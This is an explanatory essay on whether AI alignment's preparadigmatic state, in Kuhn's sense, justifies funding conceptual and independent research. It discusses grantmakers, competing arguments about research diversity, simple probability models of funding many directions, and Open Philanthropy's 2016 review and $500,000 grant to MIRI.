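# The lack of a paradigm as a reason to fund conceptual and independent AI alignment research

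## What does it mean to call AI alignment preparadigmatic, and who funds work of this kind?

AI alignment is the technical problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable AI systems compatible with human values. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, adds that this compatibility must hold in worst cases, under deliberate attack and in unfamiliar conditions. Navaie treats alignment as a core part of AI safety, a wider field that also includes organisational processes and regulation.

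Many people who work on AI alignment call their field preparadigmatic, meaning roughly that researchers do not yet share a set of problems, methods and standards. The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), a study of how sciences develop. Some people in the field argue that if nobody yet knows how to frame the problem, funders should pay people to look for new framings, including people who work alone and outside any institution. The strength of this argument depends on what the label means and which work it fits.

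### Kuhn on science before a first paradigm

Kuhn, a physicist turned historian, spent a year among social scientists starting in 1958 and noticed how often they openly disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. Physicists and chemists rarely argued about such questions, though he doubted that they had firmer answers. He attributed the difference to paradigms, which he defined as "universally recognized scientific achievements" that for a time give a community its model problems and solutions.

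A paradigm in Kuhn's sense is first a concrete piece of work and only then a doctrine. His examples include Newton's *Principia* and Lavoisier's *Chemistry*. Each was impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve. Students who learn the field from the same models come to share its rules and standards. Kuhn calls the research that builds on such an achievement "normal science", and it seldom questions the field's fundamentals.

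Kuhn's main example of the preparadigmatic condition is optics before Newton. From antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century, no single view of light won general acceptance. Some held that light consisted of particles coming off material bodies, others that it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others that the medium interacted with something the eye gave out. Each school treated the observations its own theory explained best as central, and handled the rest with ad hoc additions or left them for later. No writer could assume a shared body of belief, so each rebuilt the subject from its foundations and chose his experiments fairly freely. In their books, these writers argued with rival schools as much as they investigated light. Kuhn insists that they were scientists and that Newton drew on their concepts and techniques, but he judges that the net result of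 their work was "something less than science".

Eighteenth-century research on electricity shows how a preparadigmatic period can end. Kuhn argues that without a paradigm, every fact that might bear on a subject looks equally relevant, so early fact-gathering is nearly random. One group of experimenters escaped this because they had a theory, though a weak one. They thought of electricity as a fluid, concentrated on conduction, and struggled to explain many known cases of attraction and repulsion. But the idea of a fluid led several of them to try to bottle it, which produced the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Kuhn doubts that anyone exploring at random would have found it. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar was the best argument for his own theory, which became the paradigm even though it never accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies.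 Electricians then stopped restating fundamentals and built special equipment to study narrower, more precise questions.

These histories cover subjects that did acquire a paradigm, so they don't show that another field will. Optics took some two thousand years to get one, and Kuhn leaves open which parts of social science have one even now. He also concedes in his preface that his line between the periods before and after a paradigm is "much too schematic", because each early school already works under something much like a paradigm of its own. A field can therefore lack a paradigm even if a research group within it has settled methods, since that group may be one such school.

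### Problems, methods and standards

In Kuhn's account, a field gets its problems, methods and standards together, from an achievement that everyone imitates. A field without such an achievement may lack all three or only some. Someone who calls alignment preparadigmatic may therefore mean that its researchers have no agreed problems, no agreed methods, or no agreed way to tell good work from bad, and people in alignment rarely specify which. One participant in *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress*, an online discussion among people interested in the field, says that those who use the word do not seem to share a precise model behind it, and that most seem not to have read Kuhn.

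*A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* reports that there is no universally accepted description of the alignment problem, and that different researchers and organisations base their agendas on very different formulations of it. The guide also describes a more pessimistic view, that the field is "non-paradigmatic" and may never converge on a single paradigm. The boundaries of the wider field of AI safety are also disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a definition that includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and argues against a tendency to define the field's goal by catastrophic risks from future systems. The broader definition clearly includes research on bias or privacy, which is marginal under the narrower one.

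Dovetail, a research group, agrees that AI alignment is preparadigmatic. It works on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how ideal or powerful ones would reason. Its short page *Pre-paradigmatic* says that researchers have no generally agreed concepts, theories or methods, but do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm. Many of Dovetail's own projects therefore consist of finding definitions. Taken strictly, its claim that researchers agree on the problems contradicts the newcomer's guide. But the two may differ in how precisely they define a problem. People can agree that a powerful system might pursue the wrong goals and still disagree about which exact version of that problem researchers should try to solve.

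Alignment researchers disagree about the standards for judging finished work. Navaie points out that mainstream AI research has shared benchmarks, reproducibility checklists and peer review, though these are imperfect. A benchmark score is evidence of what a system can do. But an alignment result has to support the claim that a system will not do something, and high average scores are poor evidence that this holds in situations nobody tested or when the system behaves differently under evaluation.

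Navaie also ran a small pilot study of how alignment researchers check one another. He coded ten papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external adversarial test of its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations or the risks that remained. This is thin evidence, since one person did all the coding and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with independent verification runs up to 27.8%. The papers came from four areas: training on human feedback, adversarial testing, the study of models' internal workings, and robustness. None of these areas is mainly theoretical, though the funding argument is used mostly for theoretical work. The pilot is evidence that independent checks are missing, but only indirect evidence that researchers lack agreement, because they could agree on what a proper check would look like and still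 not carry it out.

The lack of agreed standards has the most serious consequences for a funder. A funder faced with four versions of the problem, or four methods, can pay for some work on each. But choosing between applicants within any one of them requires judging their quality. When experts apply different standards, a reviewer's verdict may reflect little more than the reviewer's school of thought.

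### Conceptual, empirical and independent research

Conceptual alignment research studies what the alignment problem is and how to frame it, mainly through argument and mathematics. Agent foundations is an example. Empirical alignment research tests methods or hypotheses through experiments on AI models, for instance by training a hidden flaw into a model and measuring whether a detection technique finds it.

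Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, distinguishes two meanings of "independent". The narrow one is self-employed, and the broad one is working without a ready-made agenda, so that researchers have to decide for themselves which problems matter. Someone who is self-employed on paper but follows a mentor or works for an alignment organisation is independent only in the narrow sense. A fully independent researcher sets their own agenda and lives on grants. Wentworth was one himself. He left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, received his first grant about a year later, and expected to earn roughly $90,000 in 2021.

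Conceptual work and independent work are different categories, although people use the same argument to defend both. Independent researchers can do experiments as well as theory. Wentworth advises grant applicants who are theorists to sketch possible experiments, and those who are experimenters to sketch the theory behind their ideas. Theorists can also hold jobs. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated survey of grantmakers, describes a funder called ILIAD that supports foundational alignment research both in organisations and by individuals outside academia. An argument for funding more theory is therefore not enough to justify funding independent researchers, since a grantmaker could accept it and hire ten theorists into an institute instead.

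### The funders

The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It reports giving more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its closest partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Long-Term Future Fund, part of the Centre for Effective Altruism's EA Funds, made small grants from 2017 until August 2026 to early and speculative projects, some of them run by individuals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, founded in 2019, runs grant rounds in which part-time evaluators recommend projects. Its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 also from Moskovitz. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million with company and philanthropic backers. Two US agencies,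 DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run AI Forge, which pays for university-led research.

These funders operate at very different scales. Manifund counts $409 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 across 232 grants, an average of about $1.8 million, and notes that its public database is incomplete. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, totaling just under $35 million, or roughly $42,000 each, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, which announces its successor. Not all of that money went to AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund falls in between, with 88 grants worth $34 million in 2025.

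For a person with an untested idea and no employer, the total amount of funding matters less than whether a funder will read their application. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees through its own research, and AI Forge's current call is open only to US universities. The Long-Term Future Fund took applications from individuals at any time, without an introduction. Because the field lacks shared standards, donors had to trust the judgement of the fund's managers. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund relied largely on managers who spent most of their working time on the kinds of work they wanted to fund, and its track record mostly reflects their judgement.

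### Which work the label has to fit

Not everyone accepts that alignment, or every part of it, is preparadigmatic. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks, took nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and the older study of artificial neural networks. Researchers who look for the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron, for example, repeat what Hubel and Wiesel did with biological neurons in 1959. Sharkey allows that interpretability could well count as preparadigmatic if it is viewed as a branch of machine learning instead. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* is more critical of the field's methods, and argues that the same kinds of technique would fail to reveal how a microprocessor works, although engineers understand it completely.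 The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since a field can inherit a paradigm and find it inadequate, and Sharkey himself is unhappy with the one he describes. Researchers also disagree about what Kuhn's history recommends. Wentworth urges them to explain their frames to one another, while others urge them to solve problems that rival schools already recognise. A grantmaker does not need to settle any of this for the whole field, because the funding argument only requires that the work the grant would pay for is preparadigmatic. Confusion in agent foundations is therefore no reason to fund another interpretability experiment that uses familiar methods and a familiar measure of success. Nor should a theorist who works on what an agent is be turned down because interpretability has good methods.

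## How does the lack of a paradigm become a reason to fund independent and conceptual research?

Calling a field preparadigmatic describes it without recommending how to fund it. An argument for particular grants also needs claims about where better ideas come from and how money can help produce them. People who use the argument seldom write out every step. In the rough outline below, a "frame" is a way of stating what the problem is and which concepts and tools apply to it.

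1. The frames that alignment researchers now use are inadequate.
2. Finding a better frame is part of the research, so funders should pay for the search itself.
3. New frames come from people who have no commitment to an existing agenda.
4. Funders should therefore pay such people, and should back many directions at once, because nobody knows which will work.

Wentworth makes the fullest version of this argument in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He calls the study of alignment and agency "especially well-suited to independent research" because people are fundamentally confused about what agency is, and because alignment is largely a problem that has not happened yet, involving technology that nobody has invented. The field therefore needs people to come up with new frames, and an independent researcher is not committed to an agenda built on the old ones.

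Wentworth wrote his guide to recruit people with technical skills who might leave a job, and he told them that the main grantmaker for such work complained of having too few good projects to fund. A funder with money left over only has to believe that an independent researcher will do something useful, but a funder short of money also has to believe that the grant would achieve less elsewhere, a comparison the guide does not make.

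### Inadequate frames or unfinished work

The argument assumes that the obstacle to solving alignment is how people conceive of the problem. The lack of a solution does not show this on its own, because researchers may have a good enough frame and not have finished the work.

In *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Adam Shimi, who ran the research incubator Refine at the alignment company Conjecture, argues that the field needs far more conceptual approaches than it has. He writes that none of the current approaches appears to yield a full solution, especially if powerful AI arrives soon, though he expects many of them to be "productive mistakes", failed attempts that later researchers can and should build on. But if the existing approaches are worth building on, funders also have a reason to pay people who work within them.

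Leo Gao treats the same step as an open question. He accepts that alignment is largely preparadigmatic and thinks there is a high chance it needs a paradigm shift before it can make substantial progress on superhuman systems. He doesn't know whether a long run of small improvements has to come before such a shift. If it does, researchers should choose metrics and make steady progress on them, but otherwise funders might do better to back mostly long shots. Gao proposes searching the history of science for an answer. The Leyden jar is one case that supports steady work, since its inventors were pursuing a weak theory they already had.

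Wentworth's point about uninvented technology is also weaker than it was in 2021. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a founder of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues that experiments on existing systems already give researchers relevant feedback, with interpretability and model evaluation as obvious examples. This argument applies less to agent foundations, where researchers may disagree about what an experiment on "agency" would measure.

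### Searching for a frame on purpose

Even if the current frames are inadequate, funding a search for a better one makes sense only if people can look for one deliberately. Kuhn's history gives limited support for that, since his paradigms begin as concrete achievements. Newton, for example, did not settle how to think about light before giving others problems to work on. Someone who spends a grant on definitions and strategy may produce a frame that nobody else adopts.

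In a discussion under his essay *Most people start with the same few bad ideas* (2022), Wentworth calls paradigm discovery "a technical problem" and says that the field will need a paradigm before it can scale up research. On this view, the search for a paradigm consists of ordinary attempts to prove and explain things, by people who are free to change the question. That is closer to what Kuhn describes. A funder can therefore expect a researcher on such a grant to produce results as well as proposals about how to think.

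### Why newcomers would find what insiders miss

The next step is to assume that commitment to an agenda stops people from finding new frames. Shimi describes how this might happen. He says that almost every attempt to create new conceptual researchers relies on mentorship by current ones, so newcomers learn the subject together with their mentor's "ontological commitments", meaning assumptions about what kinds of thing the problem involves. By the time they know enough to contribute, they find it hard to see the problem any other way. Shimi applies this to the training programmes of the time, saying that SERI MATS, which placed newcomers under established researchers, works like an accelerated PhD, producing people for agendas that already exist.

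Other people in the field have noticed the same pattern. In one exercise in the programme Wentworth taught in the summer of 2022, participants practised predicting what he or the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky would say about an idea. A commenter under his essay suspected that such habits had harmed alignment research on average by pushing people to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's concepts. Wentworth replied that he had designed the exercise to keep his views separate from the participants' own, and that in several conversations a participant had correctly predicted his objection and still disagreed with it. Both were giving their impressions, and neither compared people who had a mentor with people who did not.

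Another commenter there argues that in the earliest phase of any field, insiders share too many of the same concepts, tools, analogies and tastes, so they put a vast effort into searching a tiny part of what they could explore. Outsiders lack the experts' true beliefs as well as their false ones, so the commenter recommends pairing them with experts or adding them to expert teams, after some vetting. The argument therefore supports involving outsiders, but not having them work alone. The commenter was a senior researcher from another discipline looking for a way in, and admitted that the advice was potentially self-serving.

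Having no mentor does not make a person original. Wentworth quotes Shimi's remark that most people who try to go in a new direction end up going in the most obvious one, which everyone else has tried too. In his guide, Wentworth therefore advises researchers to draw on knowledge that others in the field lack. He took ideas about agency from systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. Someone with the usual background of programming and some machine learning should expect that others have already had their idea. So the claim about uncommitted people needs a further condition, that they bring unusual knowledge. Grantmakers can check this more easily than originality because they can see an applicant's background before the work begins.

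Shimi's historical evidence is more about variety than about outsiders. He says that answers in difficult fields often come from scraps of evidence revealed by many different approaches, which are sometimes unified only at the end. He cites Hasok Chang's study of early work on electrolysis and chemical atoms. These examples show that variety can help, but they are also the ones someone would pick when looking for cases where it did. Optics before Newton also had many approaches, and its schools did not come to agree as a result.

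### Fifty bets

People often argue for funding many research directions by analogy with venture capital. According to this argument, which Wentworth sets out in order to criticise, the best few alignment researchers achieve more than everyone else combined, and funders are not very good at telling in advance who they will be, so funders should place many uncorrelated bets.

If direction *i* has a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of success, and the directions succeed or fail independently, then the chance that all of them fail is the product of the terms (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*), and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus that product. Suppose a funder supports fifty people, each working on a different direction with a 2% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%, even though each person will almost certainly fail.

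Suppose instead that the fifty people are exploring only ten distinct directions, five to each, and that the extra four people on a direction add nothing. The chance falls to 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, about 18%, although the funder still pays fifty salaries.

That assumption is harsh, because several people working on one direction may find what a single person would miss. Suppose the 2% is the product of a 4% chance that a direction is sound and a 50% chance that one researcher makes a sound direction work. Five people working separately would succeed on a sound direction about 97% of the time. Each direction would then have about a 3.9% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of ten succeeds would be about 33%.

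Fifty directions can also fail together if they depend on the same assumption. For example, there may be an even chance that no conceptual work will finish before it is needed. If each direction has a 4% chance of success when the work finishes in time, its overall chance is still 2%, but the chance of at least one success is 44%, down from 64% if the directions were independent.

| Invented scenario, fifty funded people | Chance of at least one success |
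|---|---|
| Fifty directions, 2% each | 64% |
| Fifty directions, 2% each, with an even chance that all fail for a shared reason | 44% |
| Ten directions, where extra people help | 33% |
| Ten directions, where extra people add nothing | 18% |
| Fifty directions, 0.1% each | 5% |

The last line matters as much as the others because nobody has measured the chance that a speculative direction in alignment will succeed, and 0.1% is as defensible a guess as 2%. If the true chance is zero, no number of bets will produce a success.

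Wentworth disputes the assumption of diversity. He estimates that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some variant of training an AI to help align AI. The helper AI might interpret another model's internals, point out problems in another model's plan, or help design an aligned system. Newcomers who prefer theory or have a background in older kinds of AI tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from their behavior. Wentworth himself started with an idea of this kind.

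If three quarters of fifty newcomers count as one direction and each of the others has a direction of their own, the funder has about thirteen directions. If each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23%. This is probably too low, because two people working under the same heading could be doing quite different work. One commenter objected that proposals for AI help with alignment are "entire research topics unto themselves". The 75% is also a guess, since Wentworth labels his essay as subjective and tentative impressions. But it is hard to dispute that clustering in one direction lowers the chance of success, whether or not the popular ideas are bad, as Wentworth thinks they are.

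He still wants funders to pay newcomers, with the explicit aim of getting them from a first idea to something plausibly useful. His impression is that this takes most of them about five years, and that they get there faster if they argue with people who hold different views and look for holes in their own plans. Under this model, variety has to come from training, and a funder can't assume that applicants will already bring it.

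Another comment in the same discussion uses the lack of a paradigm to argue against broad funding. In a preparadigmatic field, the commenter says, nobody will prove that an idea works or that it fails. The commenter thinks most people should drop an idea that looks unlikely to work, though one or two might continue with it to keep the field's research varied. Two people can therefore agree that alignment has no paradigm but disagree about how many directions deserve funding, because they differ over how far to trust their current judgement of what looks promising.

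### Whether more researchers save time

The arithmetic leaves out time. Researchers who each follow a separate vision may fail to "stack", meaning that adding a second one does not produce a solution any sooner. In the extreme case, every vision would eventually succeed but would take thirty years of separate study, so fifty researchers would need as long as one.

The usual argument for funding many research directions is that most lead nowhere, and nobody can tell which until someone has followed them for a while. If so, each additional researcher makes it more likely that someone is already working on a direction that will succeed, but that direction will still take just as long to produce results. If useful results have to arrive within ten years, a funder gains a great deal from a variety of five-year projects but nothing from adding thirty-year ones. The case for funding many directions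 therefore depends on how long they take to show results, as well as how likely they are to succeed.

### A few theories or many

Roman Leventov rejects the aim of multiplying frameworks, and in *For alignment we should simultaneously use multiple theories* he quotes Shimi's call for more conceptual approaches as an example of it. He argues that any mathematical model much simpler than a person will miss some of what people value, so no single theory can "solve" alignment. He wants engineers to apply several theories to the same system, with each partly covering what the others miss. In his made-up example, one theory captures 90% of the complexity of human values, a second raises the total to 95%, and a third raises it to 97%.

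This argument supports variety only among theories that already exist. Leventov thinks people misunderstand the task if they want to spread researchers thinly in the hope that one will find the theory that rescues everybody. He also thinks it very unlikely that all existing theories of cognition and value share a blind spot. In his view, if time is short, the field should concentrate on five to seven of them at most. He would choose them for their mathematical rigour and empirical grounding, their adoption by a leading AI company, alignment group or influential researcher, and how readily engineers can build them into software.

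Part of this doesn't apply to Shimi, who doesn't expect one theory to solve alignment either. Shimi expects answers to come from many partial approaches, which is fairly close to Leventov's own picture. They actually disagree about whether the established theories share a blind spot. New frameworks add little if those theories together cover the problem, but if they all make the same mistake, the seven most mature ones will fail together. Leventov argues that any single theory must be incomplete, but gives no comparable argument that the existing set is complete enough. His second criterion would also exclude almost any new framework by an unknown researcher, however good, because nobody influential could have adopted it yet.

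The two also draw opposite lessons from short timelines. Shimi thinks they make the present approaches less likely to be enough, while Leventov thinks they leave no time for new ones to mature. The invented example gives a rough idea of how much concentrating people would have to help for Leventov to be right. Fifty directions with a 2% chance each give a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. For seven directions to match that, each would need a chance of about 13%, so putting seven people on a direction would have to make it more than six times as likely to succeed. That is plausible where progress depends on building tools, running experiments and checking one another's work, but less so where it depends on one person having an unusual idea.

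A further objection to diversity for its own sake is that researchers sometimes converge because they are right. If several people start from different fields, argue for years and end up working on the same problem, their agreement is some evidence that the problem is central, and it would be a mistake for a funder to pay one of them to leave it. Agreement among people who had the same mentor and read the same essays is much weaker evidence. A grantmaker who counts distinct directions therefore also needs to know how researchers arrived at them, because a few directions reached independently could be worth more than many chosen in order to be different.

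### Why pay people to work alone?

A funder who accepts the argument so far and wants many people to look for new frames could still hire them into an institute or a university. The argument therefore supports funding independent researchers only if self-employment protects exploration better than a job does.

*There should be more AI safety orgs* calls independent research "a temporary solution for a small subset of people". The Apollo founder says that almost nobody with a family or an established career will take the risk, and that many people prefer working in a team and get more done there. He also had the impression that women avoid independent research more than men do, though he calls his evidence anecdotal. These points weaken the argument for funding independent research, because if new frames come from people with unusual knowledge, funding that deters experienced people from other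 fields excludes many of those it most needs. Wentworth himself says that alignment has suffered from recruiting mostly undergraduates, who have not had time to build a broad technical background.

The founder agrees that funders should diversify their grants, since nobody can easily predict who will matter. He suggests a starter package for groups of up to five people, worth $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, including salary, computing and office costs. He admits to bias, having just founded an organisation himself. His proposal would give more people a place in the field, but it would not necessarily produce new frames. He is happy for a new group to begin by replicating other people's work or extending existing agendas, and expects it to develop its own ideas later.

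In a later essay, Wentworth partly concedes this point. He guesses that newcomers mature more slowly at organisations built around specific agendas, and in 2022 he named Redwood Research and OpenAI as examples. He expected them to mature faster at Conjecture and Google DeepMind, where he understood people to hold a wider range of views about alignment. If he is right, newcomers benefit from daily contact with people who disagree, which a solitary researcher may get less of than an employee. Shimi lists the lack of feedback as one of the three main obstacles for people who start on their own. His remedy was an incubator whose mentor had no agenda of his own to pass on. Leventov, in *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research*, wants more independent researchers to join teams that draw on several disciplines, rather than build new theories of intelligence in relative isolation.

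Organisations may drift towards work that is easier to fund. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a donor's grant to PIBBSS, an organisation that tries to bring a wider range of ideas into AI safety. The donor thinks the field needs a home for "weird ideas" and considers PIBBSS the best candidate. The donor's main reservation is that PIBBSS seemed to be moving from speculative research towards mainstream interpretability, a change that might attract more funding. A researcher with a personal grant does not have to change direction with an employer.

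But independent researchers also have to persuade someone to renew their funding. Wentworth tells them that to get paid, they need to explain their frames to people who think differently. A grantmaker who does not understand a frame can end the work, just as a manager can. Independence is therefore most useful when a researcher has a long grant or a choice of several funders with different tastes. A researcher with a one-year grant from the only fund that accepts applications from individuals may have less freedom to explore than a professor with a secure job.

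## How did Open Philanthropy decide whether to fund the Machine Intelligence Research Institute?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For several years it mainly publicised the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research, with a highly theoretical agenda called Agent Foundations. Its history is evidence about funding conceptual research, but has little bearing on whether to fund people who work alone, because its researchers are employees.

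Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had talked with MIRI informally for years before it considered a grant. It found MIRI hard to assess because the institute worked outside mainstream academia, on topics that did not always belong to an academic subfield, and few people clearly had the right background to evaluate the results. Open Philanthropy therefore set up an extensive review in 2016, then published a long account of its decision, including its doubts.

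### The 2016 review

MIRI sent five pieces of work from the previous eighteen months: three finished papers, a draft and an unpublished result. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. This also avoided older papers that might have involved Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was advising Open Philanthropy. The selection suited a decision about funding new hires, but was a weaker guide to the best work MIRI could do.

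Four of the five papers concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty that comes from a lack of computation rather than a lack of information. For example, nobody knows the 10<sup>100</sup>th decimal digit of π. Most people would give a probability of 1/10 that it is 7, but standard probability theory gives either 0 or 1, because the definition of π determines the digit. MIRI wanted a theory that assigns probabilities like 1/10 and still respects the logical relations between claims. The remaining paper was about reflection, or how a formal system can reason about its own proofs. A program that rewrites itself might need this to check that its next version is safe, but Gödel's theorems rule out the most straightforward way of doing it.

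Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) studied each of the four papers in detail. Open Philanthropy also commissioned external reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Three of the papers had two external reviewers each, and the reflection paper had one because suitable people were hard to find. (That adds up to seven reviewers, not eight, and the published account doesn't explain the difference.) No outsider reviewed the fifth item, a result called "logical induction", because MIRI had asked to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, attended a presentation of it and wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. At the end, he and the advisors met for a day with Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation,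 and Holden Karnofsky, the executive director.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research the funder might support. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. The advisors generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Ten years later, the leading AI systems are built on deep learning, so the scenario in which the advisors expected least from the agenda now looks more likely.

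Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. According to Open Philanthropy, the advisors estimated that the five selected items together amounted to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would produce substantially more. The estimate does not cover everything MIRI achieved on a budget of about $2 million a year.

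### What the reviewers could and could not judge

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external reviewer of the reflection paper called its results an important milestone and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The two advisors who read the paper doubted that it mattered much for safety, because they expected practical AI systems to rely on heuristics or learned reasoning rather than formal proof. One still rated it about as promising as other safety research, while the other rated it less promising than usual.

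Reviewers were less enthusiastic about "Inductive Coherence", a paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. One external reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct but could not see why the properties they established were desirable. The algorithm was also extremely slow, and someone who had to stop it early probably couldn't tell how far its current answer was from the final one. The second external reviewer was "not extremely impressed" but considered the result's significance largely subjective. An advisor gave three reasons why the paper did little for safety, but said it was very possible they had misunderstood and misjudged it.

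These experts could use ordinary academic standards to check proofs, comment on clarity and estimate how hard a result was to get. They had much less basis for judging whether a result mattered. In Kuhn's terms, they shared some of MIRI's standards but not its view of which problems were important, and the grant decision depended mostly on how important the problems were.

### MIRI's forecasts

Before sending the papers out, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict the reviews. Nate Soares, the institute's executive director, gave rough probabilities that reviewers would rate each paper good, bad or "meh". He later published these predictions, with replies to the reviewers, in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016), where he warned that he had not thought hard about the numbers.

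| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither external reviewer was impressed |
| Online learning with unbounded delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | One external reviewer found gaps in the proofs, and the other saw little that was new |
| Optimal predictors (draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Proof-producing reflection | 25% | 65% | 10% | The one external reviewer was impressed |

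The forecasts were about right for two papers and too pessimistic for the reflection paper, which the external reviewer liked best. Soares had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on online learning incorrect. One reviewer then wrote that the proofs did not establish the result, though they could probably be repaired. Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications.

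Open Philanthropy described MIRI's position more strongly, reporting that MIRI had predicted reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had far more time for discussion, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is true, a poor review is weak evidence of poor work. Soares's forecasts allow a rough estimate of how weak, because he believed that MIRI had made progress and was therefore predicting the reviews it would get if it had. He gave an 80% chance that an external reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" would answer "bad" or "meh". If the chance of such an answer without progress were 95% (an invented figure), and a funder began with even odds that MIRI had made progress, one such answer would lower the probability of progress from 50% to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95), or about 46%.

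But Soares expected Open Philanthropy's own advisors to be more favorable, giving only a 55% chance that they would answer "bad" or "meh" about the paper's progress on MIRI's agenda. With the same invented 95%, a lukewarm answer from an advisor lowers the probability from 50% to about 37%. By Soares's own numbers, Open Philanthropy therefore had more reason to listen to its advisors than to the professors. But MIRI's staff had thought the advisors would need to talk through the technical details with them first, and were surprised that Open Philanthropy gave the advisors' written reviews so much weight in its decision.

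The two sides also disagreed about what good work looks like. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a senior researcher at MIRI, had argued in an email that Soares published in part that progress in AI safety mainly meant clarifying concepts. He thought techniques usable in a safe AI would probably have very simple cores, so that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think they could have come up with them. He regarded complicated proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject. If he was right, reviewers who looked for technical difficulty were rewarding the wrong thing. But his view also makes failure hard to detect, because a simple result may be profound or trivial, and only people already working on the problem could tell which.

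Soares accepted several of the criticisms and agreed that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor the online learning paper was particularly compelling on its own. The first gave a method for respecting logical relations between claims, and the second gave a method for learning from observed patterns. MIRI was interested because the simplest ways of doing these two things did not fit together, and attempts to combine them had led to logical induction. Soares also said that choosing which problems to work on depended on mathematical intuitions that were very hard to convey. He hoped that outsiders could judge those intuitions more objectively once MIRI had a record of solving or failing to solve problems.

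### Why Open Philanthropy paid $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this because it had reservations about the research. It thought any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year could be justified, and chose $500,000 as the amount that would best signal its attitude. MIRI (2016) announced this as its largest grant to date and hoped to double its research team again with help from other donors.

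The main argument for giving MIRI any money was that Open Philanthropy might have misjudged its research. MIRI had worked on AI risk for many years when few others did, and it was hard to find people clearly qualified to assess the results. Of the advisors, Christiano had thought about the subject the longest and tended to be the most optimistic, perhaps because he understood it better. If the research was more promising than it looked, supporting it could be very valuable, especially because traditional funders were less likely to pay for it than for most other safety work.

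Open Philanthropy also valued MIRI's unusual outlook. MIRI thought catastrophic accidents more likely than most others did and was pessimistic about preventing them, which might make it good at finding ways that standard approaches could fail. A grant might also bring more technical people into the field without taking them away from better places. The other reasons had little to do with the state of the science. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with helping to publicise and sharpen the problem of giving AI systems the right values, which MIRI had written about in depth as early as 2001. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the great deal of time they had spent on the review.

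Part of Open Philanthropy's reasoning resembles the argument for funding new frames, though the write-up does not use the word "preparadigmatic". In both, experts cannot reliably say which work is good, success would be very valuable, and a funder gains from supporting people who think differently. But Open Philanthropy did not share the premise that existing approaches were inadequate. Its staff and advisors guessed that safety research would do best in close contact with the latest work in machine learning, and MIRI had little such contact. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI's agenda as a hedge in case that guess was wrong.

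This uncertainty supports a grant only because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. If the experts misjudged MIRI, its work could be worthless or very important. Worthless work would waste $500,000 and some of the researchers' time, while important work might help prevent a disaster. The same reasoning applies to any obscure project that promises enough, so it doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy chose this one. Open Philanthropy needed evidence about MIRI itself, and found some in the institute's history of raising problems early and in the researchers it had inspired or assisted.

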